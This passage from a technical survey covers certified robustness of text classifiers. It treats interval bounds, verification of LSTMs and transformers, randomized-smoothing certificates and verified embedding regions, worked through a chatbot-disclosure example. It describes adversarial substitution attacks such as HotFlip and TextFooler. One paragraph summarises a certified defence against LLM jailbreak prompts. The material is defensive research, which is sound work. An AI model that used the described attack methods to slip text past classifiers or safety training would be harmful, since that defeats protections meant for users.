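| IMDB, LSTM | Interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, attention | Interval bounds | 73.7% | 72.4% |

For the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, the true robust accuracy on the 1,000 test reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the one trained on random swaps, it lies between 0.3% and 35.2%, so the certificate is almost useless for judging how robust that network is. Interval bounds are informative for the first network mainly because training kept them tight.

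Making the convolutional network robust lowered its ordinary accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the attack on them took over three hours.

The lists of allowed substitutions are weaker than the proofs, because some substitutions change a review's meaning. Among the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "the worst of the vignettes" becomes "the toughest of the vignettes", and "badly written" becomes "desperately written". In a long negative review, the other words still make the verdict clear. In a short one, replacing "worst" with "toughest" could remove the only criticism, yet the classifier would still have to label the review negative to be certified. Judges in Morris and colleagues' study gave GeneticAttack low ratings for preserving meaning. Jia and colleagues' rules differ somewhat, so those ratings don't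 transfer exactly, but they are a reason to inspect the lists before trusting a certificate based on them.

### Limiting the number of changes

Few people would replace every word in a sentence at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certify against at most δ substitutions. A box around the word vectors fits this set poorly because the box also contains sentences in which every word has changed.

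They use a simplex instead, a convex shape whose corners come from single swaps. Let x₀ be the original sentence's word vectors placed end to end, and let p₁, …, p_M be the same for each of the M sentences that differ from it by one permitted swap. When δ = 1, the shape is the smallest convex one that contains x₀ and all the pₘ. For larger budgets, Huang and colleagues stretch it away from x₀, which moves each pₘ to

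*zₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).*

The stretched shape contains every sentence with up to δ swaps. Each swap changes a different part of the long vector, so a sentence with δ swaps equals x₀ plus δ separate changes (pₘ − x₀). That sum is the average of the δ matching corners zₘ, and a convex shape contains every average of its corners. For a sentence with fewer swaps, x₀ fills the remaining places in the average.

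In the two-word example, suppose the original sentence has the values 0.6 and 0.5. With one swap allowed, the corners of the simplex are (0.6, 0.5), (1.0, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), so x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5, compared with 1.8 for the box. With two swaps allowed, the outer corners move to (1.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 1.1), and the sum can reach 1.9, so the simplex is looser than the box. The simplex helps when the number of allowed swaps is small compared with the number of words that could change.

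Huang and colleagues pass every corner through the first layer, take the smallest and largest outputs, and use ordinary intervals for the later layers. They tested small convolutional networks on sentences from film reviews (SST) with up to three changes, and on news items (AG News) with up to two. The word lists came from a paraphrase database, and the character changes were adjacent-key typing errors.

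With such small budgets, they could also classify every permitted version of each text, which gives the exact robust accuracy. The table compares this with accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that searches for the most damaging substitutions. Adversarial training adds the altered texts from this attack to the training data.

| Data and type of change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
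|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, characters | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, words | Interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, characters | Interval bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The first row shows how much an attack can overestimate robustness. HotFlip left 74.9% of answers correct, but for roughly two-thirds of those sentences, some other combination of typing errors changed the answer. At this budget, a single SST sentence could have as many as 1,436,026 permitted versions, so HotFlip could easily miss one that changed the answer.

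For word substitutions, the largest set had only 5,136 versions of a sentence, and the attack's estimate of robust accuracy was off by about two points. Compared with adversarial training, training with interval bounds raised exact robust accuracy by 1.9 points but reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points, so it was not clearly better overall. Exhaustive checking still found word-level failures that the attack had missed. In a sentence about a kind of film that "hollywood too rarely provides", replacing "provides" with "gives" changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

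The interval method also verified up to 33.2% more examples with counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms close together and so shrink the simplex. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to become looser in deeper ones.

### Recurrent networks

An LSTM carries a hidden state from each word to the next, and its gates multiply varying numbers together. Jia and colleagues bound each product by multiplying the limits of the two numbers in all four combinations and keeping the smallest and largest results. If x lies in [0.6, 1.0] and y in [−0.5, 0.8], the four products are −0.3, 0.48, −0.5 and 0.8, so xy lies in [−0.5, 0.8]. The state's range then feeds into the next step, and any excess width can grow with each word. This may be why the LSTM had lower certified accuracy than the convolutional network in their tests, although its accuracy under attack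 was lower too.

Some certification methods can't handle recurrent networks. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, covers changes that a user specifies as rules, but its bounds require the first layer to be affine. In 2021 the three followed it with Abstractive Recursive Certification (ARC), which *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes as a way to certify recurrent networks against such changes.

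Recursion suits an LSTM because the state after a word depends only on that word and the state before it. A verifier can keep one box of possible states for each position and each number of changes used so far. For example, the box for six words read and two changes used covers the states reached if both changes came earlier and the sixth word is the original, or if one change came earlier and the sixth word is a substitute. The number of boxes grows with the length of the sentence and the number of changes allowed, while the number of possible altered sentences grows exponentially.

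Merging many states into one box makes the bounds somewhat looser again. *S-GBT* (2026) notes that ARC becomes less effective as the number of allowed substitutions rises. Its own method limits how much the model's gradients can vary as the input changes, and its experiments show higher certified robustness on several datasets.

### Transformers

The encoders that later sections rely on are mostly transformers, such as BERT. A transformer's attention layers replace each word's vector with a weighted average over all the words, so a swap at one position affects every other position. The weights depend on dot products between vectors that both vary. A softmax then turns the dot products s₁, …, s_m into weights that sum to 1:

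*weight of word c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_m)).*

The weight is largest when s_c is at its upper limit and every other score is at its lower limit. For two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each weight is therefore at most e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Either weight can reach 0.73, but not both, because they must sum to 1. The intervals bound each weight separately, so the next layer's bounds must also cover the impossible case where both weights are 0.73.

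The attention classifier that Jia and colleagues certified on SNLI applies attention only once, between the two sentences. A transformer stacks many attention layers, so verifiers for transformers try to track how quantities vary together. For example, if x lies in [0.6, 1.0], it can be written as 0.8 + 0.2e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Both copies of x in x − x then contain the same e, so the difference is exactly 0. A zonotope is a set in which every coordinate is written this way, as a constant plus multiples of shared variables like e.

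In 2020, Shi, Zhang and colleagues bounded the network's operations above and below by linear functions. DeepT, published by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues in 2021, uses zonotopes instead. Both methods must approximate dot products and the softmax, which are not linear, and this reintroduces some slack at every layer. Work on tighter approximations continues in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

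When a verifier fails to certify a transformer, it is hard to know whether the network isn't robust or the verifier is too weak. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) addresses this by constructing attention networks that are robust by design. One construction uses a simplified attention without the softmax, in which each word gives one other word at least ρ times as much weight as all the rest combined. That word's share is then at least ρ/(1 + ρ), or 90% when ρ = 9, so the output stays close to a single known vector. If the output can't drift far enough to overcome the classifier's margin, the network is robust, and a verifier that can't certify it is too loose or too slow. SoundnessBench tests for the opposite error, certifying a network that is not robust.

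It remains unclear how large a transformer these methods can certify against every substitution. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) describes interval bounds as too loose to extend to BERT. The 2026 verification competition included a network larger than BERT's basic version, but it was an image classifier, so its size is a poor guide to what is feasible for stacked attention layers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies BERT by random sampling, which gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

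### How far a sentence is from a different answer

A certificate for a fixed set gives a yes or no. Some researchers instead measure how much a text can change before the classifier's answer does. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define the maximal safe radius of an embedded text x as the largest ε for which

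*N(x′) and N(x) give the same class for every x′ within distance ε of x,*

where N is the network and only the vectors of chosen words may vary. Computing this radius exactly is NP-hard, so they bound it from both sides. For the lower bound, they enclose each activation function between straight lines and find a distance within which the class provably never changes. For the upper bound, a tree search tries actual words of a suitable part of speech, and the distance to any swap that changes the class is an upper limit on the radius.

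The two bounds are far apart. On IMDB with 50-dimensional GloVe word vectors, the average lower bound for a single word is 0.018 of the diameter of the embedding space, and the average upper bound is 0.951. On SST the figures are 0.007 and 0.646. When the search found no successful swap, La Malfa and colleagues recorded the full diameter, so a high upper bound may show only that the search failed. The lower bound can be small because it has to hold for every vector within the radius, including vectors that match no word.

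The lower bound also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. On SST, with vectors the classifier learned itself, the bound fell from 0.278 in 5 dimensions to 0.002 in 100. For some words in IMDB reviews, the lower bound exceeded the diameter, which proves that replacing one of them with any other word in the vocabulary would not change the classifier's answer. This is reassuring for a word like "the", but would be less so for the only adjective in a review.

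Distance between vectors is hard to interpret. For example, the tree search found that replacing "many" with "worst" in one positive review changed the classifier's prediction to "negative". The new prediction may have been correct, but the swap still counts as a limit on the classifier's robustness.

Sun and Ruan's TextVerifier counts changed words instead. It tries every permitted sentence with one change, then every one with two, and so on. The ten-word sentence with four substitutes per word has 40 variants with one change, 720 with two and 7,680 with three. If no sentence with up to p changes alters the answer, the classifier is provably robust to p changes. If a sentence with p changes alters the answer and none with fewer does, p is the minimum number of changes needed.

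While this runs, a separate search looks for any altered sentence that changes the answer, then restores as many of the original words as it can. The result is an upper limit, available at any time. For one Yelp review, the lower and upper limits were 1 and 9 after the first round and met at 3 in the third.

TextVerifier needs only the classifier's outputs, so the size of the network matters much less than the number of sentences to try. In a test with 1,000 sentences, BERT classified almost 900 correctly, and the limits met within two rounds for over 850 of these. The limits meet when the tool finds a sentence that changes the answer, so one or two substitutions were apparently enough to change BERT's answer on most of them. However, Sun and Ruan select synonyms the same way as TextFooler, and Morris and colleagues found that many of TextFooler's swaps change the meaning, so some of BERT's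 changed answers may be correct.

Long sentences and long synonym lists slow the search, and Sun and Ruan limited both in their experiments. When only a few changes are allowed, the proof is exact and simple, but it covers very few of the ways a person might reword a sentence.

### What substitution sets leave out

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), who had both worked on the maximal safe radius, criticized this approach in *The King is Naked*. They argue that researchers took their notion of robustness from image classification, where it fits, and that it covers too little when applied to language. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" will also handle "the film was nice", but it may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion in different words and a different structure.

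Critics also object that the substitution sets can include words that change a sentence's meaning. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so the neighbourhood of "good" may contain "bad". A classifier trained to ignore such swaps would become worse at judging sentiment. Using continuous regions of vectors adds another problem, the embedding gap, because verification can fail on vectors that match no word.

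La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's alternative starts from a linguistic rule, such as negation. The rule generates new sentences from an original, and an ideal judge (in practice, a person) rejects any that don't fit the task. A classifier with normal accuracy p is semantically robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new sentences is at least p − τ, for some small tolerance τ. The rule may change the correct answer, as when "the movie was good" becomes "it is false that the movie is good", and the classifier then has to change its answer too. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska report that models that are robust in the usual sense fail on complex linguistic phenomena of this kind.

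This definition covers more of language but provides no guarantee. An average over generated sentences is a test result, and it can hide individual failures that a certificate would rule out. The definition also requires a judgment about every new sentence, and people disagree about difficult cases.

Substitution sets have the practical advantage of being explicit. Anyone can look up the list of substitutes for "worst", object to "toughest" and remove it. Deciding whether a sentence belongs to the set requires no encoder or distance threshold, and for small sets a computer can check every member, as Huang and colleagues did. A classifier that changes its answer when "gives" replaces "provides" has a fault. Jia and colleagues describe robustness to substitutions as necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

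That is a good defence of substitution sets as a minimum standard, but not as a model of paraphrase. Even among word swaps, the set covers only those its designer thought of. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) points out that most certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, although an attacker can use any synonym. Ordinary users can also choose synonyms outside the list.

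Changes of syntax are a more basic limitation, and Huang and colleagues explicitly place syntactic paraphrases outside what they verify. The chatbot question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" has nine words, and so does its rewording "If you are a chatbot, can u tell me?" They are the same nine words in a different order. To reach the second sentence by substitution, the list for each position would need the word that now stands there:

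| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | can | u | tell | me | if | you | are | a | chatbot |
| Reworded | if | you | are | a | chatbot | can | u | tell | me |

Only the second column is a plausible synonym pair. No synonym list would include "are" for "tell" or "me" for "chatbot". If someone added these words anyway, the substitutions could be combined freely to make 2⁹ = 512 sentences, nearly all of them nonsense like "Can u are me if you are a me?" The certificate would then have to show that the classifier gives all 512 the same class, just to cover the one rewording that anybody might write. "Am I talking to a machine?" has only six words, so one-for-one substitutions could not produce it, however long the lists were.

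## Certifying by majority vote over randomly altered text

Randomised smoothing uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works on networks of any size, including complete language models, whereas interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper. Most versions for text certify the whole system, from the words to the class, which avoids the embedding gap. However, they usually certify changes to only a few words.

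### From random copies to a certificate

The method starts with an ordinary text classifier h, called the base classifier, and builds a voting classifier g from it:

1. Alter the text at random, for instance by hiding most of its words.
2. Run h on the altered copy, and repeat this for thousands of copies.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.
4. Put a lower confidence bound on that class's share of the vote, because a sample can overstate it by luck.
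5. Calculate how much of the vote a given number of changes to the original text could affect. If the winning class would keep its majority after losing all those votes, the certificate covers that number of changes.

If T(x) is a random copy of the text x, then

*g(x) = the class c for which the probability that h(T(x)) = c is largest.*

The certified radius is the largest number of changes the certificate covers. The bound in step 4 is usually computed at a 95% confidence level. If the bound is correct, the guarantee holds for every text within the radius, including one an attacker chose.

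The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, as Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) set out in *Text-CRS*. The original network h may still change its answer when a user replaces one word with a synonym, so a company that certified g but deployed h to save computation would have no guarantee. Deploying g means running h on many altered copies of each incoming message. g is accurate only if h can classify heavily altered text, so researchers often fine-tune h on altered copies.

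### Two visible words out of twenty

Masking, which replaces words with a placeholder, shows how far a certificate of this type can reach. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each copy leaves 2 of them visible, and an attacker changes d words. Now apply the same mask to the original and the attacked sentence. If the attacker changed neither visible word, the two copies are identical and h gives them the same class. A vote can change only if at least one visible word is new. The chance of this, using the formula that Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give in *CluCERT*, is

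*Δ = 1 − C(20 − d, 2) / C(20, 2),*

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(20, 2) = 190 possible pairs of visible words. If the attacker changes two words, 153 of these pairs avoid both, so Δ = 37/190, or about 0.195. In the worst case the winning class loses every vote that could change, so it needs a share above 0.5 + Δ to begin with.

| Words changed | Chance that a visible word is new | Share of votes needed |
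|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.947 |
| 6 | 0.521 | Impossible |
| 10 | 0.763 | Impossible |

Even a unanimous vote certifies at most five changed words, far too few to cover a rewrite of half the sentence. No calculation based on the votes alone could raise this limit, because a base classifier that switched class whenever the text contained an unfamiliar word would also vote unanimously on the original sentence, and six changed words would overturn its majority.

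Hiding more words helps only a little. With one visible word, Δ is d/20, so the limit rises to nine changed words, but h then has to classify each copy from a single word. With ten visible words, a single change affects half the copies and the method can't certify anything. No setting certifies a rewrite of half the words. Longer texts barely help, since the limit for a 200-word text with 20 visible words is six changed words.

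A computer could classify all 190 copies of the short sentence, but the 200-word text has about 10²⁷ copies, so the share of votes has to be estimated from a sample. Sampling can reduce the certified radius by one word. If the classifier assigns 800 of 1,000 sampled copies of the short sentence to the winning class, the 95% lower bound on that class's share is about 0.778, just below the 0.784 needed to certify three changed words, so the certificate covers only two. With 4,000 sampled copies and the same 80% share, the bound rises to about 0.789 and the certificate covers three.

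### Synonyms, insertions, deletions and reordering

SAFER (2020) makes altered copies of a text by replacing words with random synonyms. It certifies only against swaps from its synonym lists, so the limits of those lists also apply to its guarantee.

In 2023, Text-CRS extended smoothing to four operations, each with its own type of random change. For synonym swaps, it picks close synonyms more often, whereas SAFER picks all listed synonyms with equal probability. It shuffles words for reordering, adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors for insertion, and sets some word vectors to zero for deletion. Zhang and colleagues tested it with an LSTM and BERT on news items, Amazon reviews and IMDB reviews, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%.

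The Gaussian case shows what such a radius measures. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two leading classes have shares p_A and p_B, the standard result certifies every change to the vectors of total length up to

*R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),*

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. With σ = 1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 1.28. This is a distance between vectors, and the number of real words that fit within it depends on the word embeddings. The embedding gap therefore returns.

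Text-CRS does much worse when the certificate has to cover every text within a given number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by this standard, Text-CRS certifies no edits for texts longer than two words. Both results can be correct because the two groups certify different sets of altered texts, but the 81.7% should not be read as robustness to ordinary editing.

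Because it covers word reordering, Text-CRS comes closer to handling changes of syntax than any synonym list does. But every word in "If you are a chatbot, can u tell me?" is four or five places from its position in the original question, so a certificate would need a large reordering radius to cover the change. Zhang and colleagues exclude whole-sentence paraphrases because, they say, such attacks have difficulty preserving the meaning.

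### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of words that someone must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into another. To certify against it, CERT-ED makes copies by deleting each word with a fixed probability p. Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of those positions, and the copies of the original and the attacked text are then identical. At most 1 − pʳ of the vote can therefore change, and a similar argument covers insertions and deletions. If μ₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified radius is

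*r = log((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2) / log(p), rounded down.*

For a unanimous vote, this reduces to the largest number of edits r for which pʳ is above one half, where p is the deletion rate. At 90% deletion the limit is six edits, since 0.9⁶ is 0.531 and 0.9⁷ is 0.478, and at 95% deletion the limit is thirteen.

Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, as the base classifier. They tried deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the table shows the rate they highlighted for each dataset. LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable news.

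| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about equally long, but the median radius for emails is three times as large, probably because signs of spam occur throughout an email, while one adjective can decide a review's sentiment. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment when they discuss the method's limits.

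*AdaptDel*, by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, because long texts remain recognisable after losing a larger share of their words. A version tuned separately for each range of lengths raised the mean radius on SpamAssassin from 5.03 to 12.35 edits, but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 96.9%. On IMDB the gain was smaller, with a mean radius of 2.77 compared with 2.35 for CERT-ED. The method runs the base classifier 5,000 times per text, which took around two seconds on an A100 graphics processor.

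The 2025 study also counts the texts that each certificate covers. For the median SpamAssassin email, the count is more than 10⁷², about 34 orders of magnitude above CERT-ED's. Such counts are a poor guide to how many paraphrases a certificate covers, because replacing just one word of a 228-word email with any entry from a vocabulary of 50,265 gives more than 11 million texts, nearly all of them nonsense. The larger certificates also did not clearly improve resistance to attack. On 200 IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, AdaptDel stayed correct on 48.5% and CERT-ED on 53.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

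Edit distance also ranks the rewordings of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" badly. The counts below ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Rewording | Edits | Still calls for disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Can u tell me whether you are a chatbot? | 1 | Yes |
| Can u tell me if Alexa is a chatbot? | 2 | No |
| If you are a chatbot, can u tell me? | 8 | Yes |
| Am I talking to a machine? | 8 | Yes |

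A certificate with a radius of two would prove that the classifier gets the Alexa question wrong, and a certificate would need a radius of eight to cover either of the last two paraphrases. Huang and colleagues therefore call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

Short questions are also harder to certify because deletion often removes every word. At 90% deletion, 39% of the copies of a nine-word question are empty, and h has to give all of these the same class. A sensible classifier would label an empty message as not calling for disclosure. The disclosure class could then get at most 61% of the vote, which certifies only one edit. A deletion rate of 80% allows two edits, and no other rate allows more. For questions of this length, the method could barely cover the Alexa question and could not cover either of the distant paraphrases.

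### Large language models as the base classifier

Voting doesn't require access to a model's weights, so the base classifier can also be a commercial language model. Wang and colleagues do this with ChatGPT-3.5. In CluCERT, a language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then masks random words, fills the gaps with synonyms, embeds the resulting copies with BERT, and keeps only the largest cluster of similar copies for the vote. The table gives the average certified radius, with 1,000 copies per text. RanMASK only masks words, SelfDenoise also has a language model fill the gaps, and both used the same shortened texts. GSM8K contains math word problems.

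| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, because looking up synonyms takes less computation than asking a language model for them. Even if its radii are correct, they allow changes to only one to four words of the shortened text. If a user changes one word of the original message, the language model may select different words for the shortened text, and the certificate does not cover this selection step.

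The radii may also be unproven. The counting argument requires the masked copies of the original and attacked texts to be identical whenever the mask hides every changed word. This holds if the gaps stay blank, but CluCERT fills them with synonyms of the hidden words. If an attacker replaces "good" with "poor", CluCERT may fill the gap with "great" in the original and "bad" in the attacked text. The argument also assumes that masks are uniformly random, but the vote uses only the copies that survive clustering.

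CluCERT also multiplies Δ by a factor γ, the chance that the answer changes when a changed word is visible. The simple bound sets γ to 1. Wang and colleagues approximate γ by the winning class's share of the vote, assuming that a copy's vote is roughly independent of whether it shows a changed word. An attacker would look for words that break this assumption, such as "chatbot" in a question about chatbots. In the 20-word example, with an exact vote share of 80%, the approximation raises the radius from three words to four.

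For word problems, CluCERT reports an average certified radius of 1.16. Changing one number in a problem usually changes the correct answer, so a model that solves both versions must give different answers, and its true radius against arbitrary word changes is zero. A positive radius makes sense for such a model only if the permitted changes are limited to synonyms, but the certificate's definition does not limit them that way. The CluCERT radii are therefore better treated as estimates of robustness than as proofs.

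The same counting argument appears in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which aims to protect language models from prompts written to get around their safety training. It divides the tokens (words or parts of words) into structural and semantic ones, and certifies robustness to a certain number of changes to the semantic tokens, assuming that an attacker can't alter the structural ones. The guarantee doesn't cover a paraphrase that changes a structural token or the number of tokens.

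### Guarantees for most random changes

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) gives a different type of certificate. It guarantees that a model answers correctly on at least a stated share of randomly altered prompts, here 90%, rather than in the worst case. This certificate has no radius in words. It depends on how the alterations affect the model's margin, the lead of the correct answer over the other answers.

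A simple version uses Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 90% of cases lie within about 3.16 standard deviations of the average. Suppose the margin on the clean prompt is 2.0, and random alterations reduce it by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The drop in those 90% of cases could then be as large as 1.0 + 3.16 × 0.4 = 2.26, which exceeds the margin, so the prompt gets no certificate. If a correction cuts the average drop to 0.4 and the standard deviation stays the same, this bound falls to 1.66 and the prompt is certified.

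Zhou and colleagues found that random alterations often push a model's outputs in a consistent direction. To correct for this, they fit a linear formula that predicts the shift, then subtract the predicted shift. They call this debiasing. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B on classification tasks, with 200 prompts per task and 200 alterations of each prompt. Format alterations changed the layout of the prompt template. Text alterations added typing errors, look-alike or invisible characters, and markup. The table shows the average share of prompts that received a certificate before and after debiasing.

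| Model | Format alterations | Text alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% → 17.4% | 20.7% → 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% → 36.4% | 8.8% → 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% → 55.7% | 32.4% → 63.8% |

The corrected model needs only one run per prompt, while voting needs thousands. However, fitting the correction requires access to the model's weights and a set of clean and altered prompts. In the tests with text alterations, the correction also lowered accuracy on clean prompts, averaged over the classes, by 16.4% for Llama, 12.8% for Olmo and 1.1% for Qwen. Accuracy on the altered versions of certified prompts was close to 100%, so the guarantees were conservative for the alterations tested.

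A guarantee for 90% of alterations permits failures that a worst-case certificate would rule out. Suppose a disclosure classifier handles 194 of 200 rewordings of a question correctly. It could meet the 90% standard, yet a user who chose one of the other six would get no disclosure, even after asking again in the same words. An attacker could try rewordings until they found one of the six. A certificate with a radius of two edits would rule out both failures within that radius, but most paraphrases that people write are more than two edits away.

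One advantage of the average guarantee for paraphrase is that the alterations don't have to be small. A researcher could replace the typing errors with paraphrases from Vicuna, even ones that differ from the original in every word, measure how they change the margin, and bound the share that cause a wrong answer. But someone would first have to remove the paraphrases that change the class, and the bound would apply only to the kind Vicuna tends to write, which may be quite different from how users phrase their questions.

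## Building, training and verifying regions around embedded paraphrases

A certificate based on the number of changed words is unlikely to cover both "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and "Am I talking to a machine?" But an encoder may map the two questions to nearby vectors, and a verified region around those vectors would cover both.

Casadio and colleagues build certificates of this type in five steps:

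1. Reword each sentence of the class that matters, using the rules and language models described earlier.
2. Embed the sentence and its rewordings.
3. Draw a box around the embeddings.
4. Train the classifier head to give the right class throughout each box.
5. Run a verifier to find out which boxes it can prove.

A researcher can change one step and keep the others, which makes it possible to find out how much each one matters.

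### Two datasets and a small network

The robot-identity data come from sentence templates, crowd workers and older collections. The second dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 non-medical ones. The medical queries come from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs, and Casadio and colleagues keep only those that a medical practitioner labelled as medical.

The robot-identity positive class contains many wordings of one question, while the medical positive class contains questions about unrelated complaints. In both datasets, the negative class is everything else and has no common meaning, so the boxes go around positive sentences only. There are 989 medical boxes. The published tables list 3,400 boxes for the robot-identity data, but the total volumes and the numbers of rewordings are both consistent with 2,890. That is 85% of the positive sentences, probably the share used for training.

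The first experiments use a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters. In *ANTONIO*, which presents the software for these steps, Casadio and colleagues explain that the encoder represents each sentence as 384 numbers, which principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces to a smaller set. PCA keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the rest. This speeds up verification and tightens the bounds.

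The classifier head has the same layout as the safeNLP networks, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. With ordinary training, it correctly classifies 93.57% of the robot-identity test sentences and 94.49% of the medical ones.

The proof covers only this head, not the encoder or PCA. PCA also adds a risk, because two sentences whose embeddings differ only in the directions it discards become the same 30 numbers, and no head could tell them apart.

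### Cubes, boxes and convex hulls

An epsilon-cube has the same width in every dimension, regardless of the rewordings. In each dimension, a semantic box runs from the smallest to the largest value among the embeddings of the sentence and its rewordings. If their first coordinates are 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15, the box is 0.06 wide in that dimension, and it may be much wider or narrower in the next.

The closest convex fit is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Constructing it takes time that grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, or about 10⁵² steps for 2,890 points in 30 dimensions. Constructing a box requires only the minimum and maximum in each dimension.

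A hull around one sentence and six rewordings would be easier to describe, but too thin to be useful. Seven points in 30 dimensions form a shape with at most six dimensions, just as three points in a room form a flat triangle, so the embedding of a new sentence would almost never fall inside the hull. A box usually has some width in all 30 dimensions, so it can contain new paraphrases, but it can also contain sentences with other meanings.

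Volumes in 30 dimensions are hard to interpret. A cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so its volume is 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. With ε = 0.005, the sides are a tenth as long and the volume is 10⁻⁶⁰. A modest difference in width can therefore produce a huge difference in volume, so it is often more helpful to compare regions by the side length of a cube with the same volume.

### Rotating, shrinking and clustering

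A box with horizontal and vertical sides fits badly when the points lie along a diagonal. For the four points (0, 0), (4, 4), (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), the smallest such box measures 4 by 4 and has an area of 16. The smallest box rotated to line up with the diagonal measures about 5.66 by 1.41 and has an area of 8.

Casadio and colleagues find suitable axes with singular value decomposition. They put the embeddings in the rows of a matrix X and factor it as

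*X = UΣVᵀ.*

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the data extend along them. Multiplying X by V makes these directions the new axes. The distances between sentences stay the same, but the boxes tend to fit more closely. ANTONIO rotates the dataset as a whole, so the new axes may not suit the rewordings of every sentence.

A box around many sentences can also contain training sentences of the wrong class. The shrinking algorithm removes them one at a time. In each dimension, it finds the wall nearer to the unwanted sentence and counts how many wanted sentences the box would lose if that wall moved just past it. It then moves the wall that would exclude the fewest wanted sentences. Suppose a two-dimensional box runs from 0 to 10 in each dimension and the unwanted sentence is at (9, 4). If moving the right wall to just below 9 would lose three wanted sentences,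 and moving the bottom wall to just above 4 would lose twenty, the algorithm moves the right wall.

Only one wall moves, so close rewordings of the unwanted sentence may remain inside the box. If the head classifies any of them correctly, the box can't pass verification. There may also be a rounding problem, because the algorithm moves the wall past the sentence by only e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding such a small number to a coordinate like 0.3 leaves it unchanged. Unless the software handles this separately, the unwanted sentence stays on the wall and still counts as inside.

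Another option is to cluster the positive sentences with k-means, which groups nearby points, and draw a box around each cluster. The table shows how many of these regions the verifier ERAN could prove for heads with ordinary training. Where the datasets differ, the robot-identity figure comes first.

| Region | Side of a cube of the same volume | Verified, robot identity | Verified, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
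| One shrunken box | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0% | 0% |
| Boxes around 50 clusters | 0.29 / 0.34 | 0% | 0% |
| Boxes around 250 clusters | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.41% | 4.08% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0% | 5.00% |
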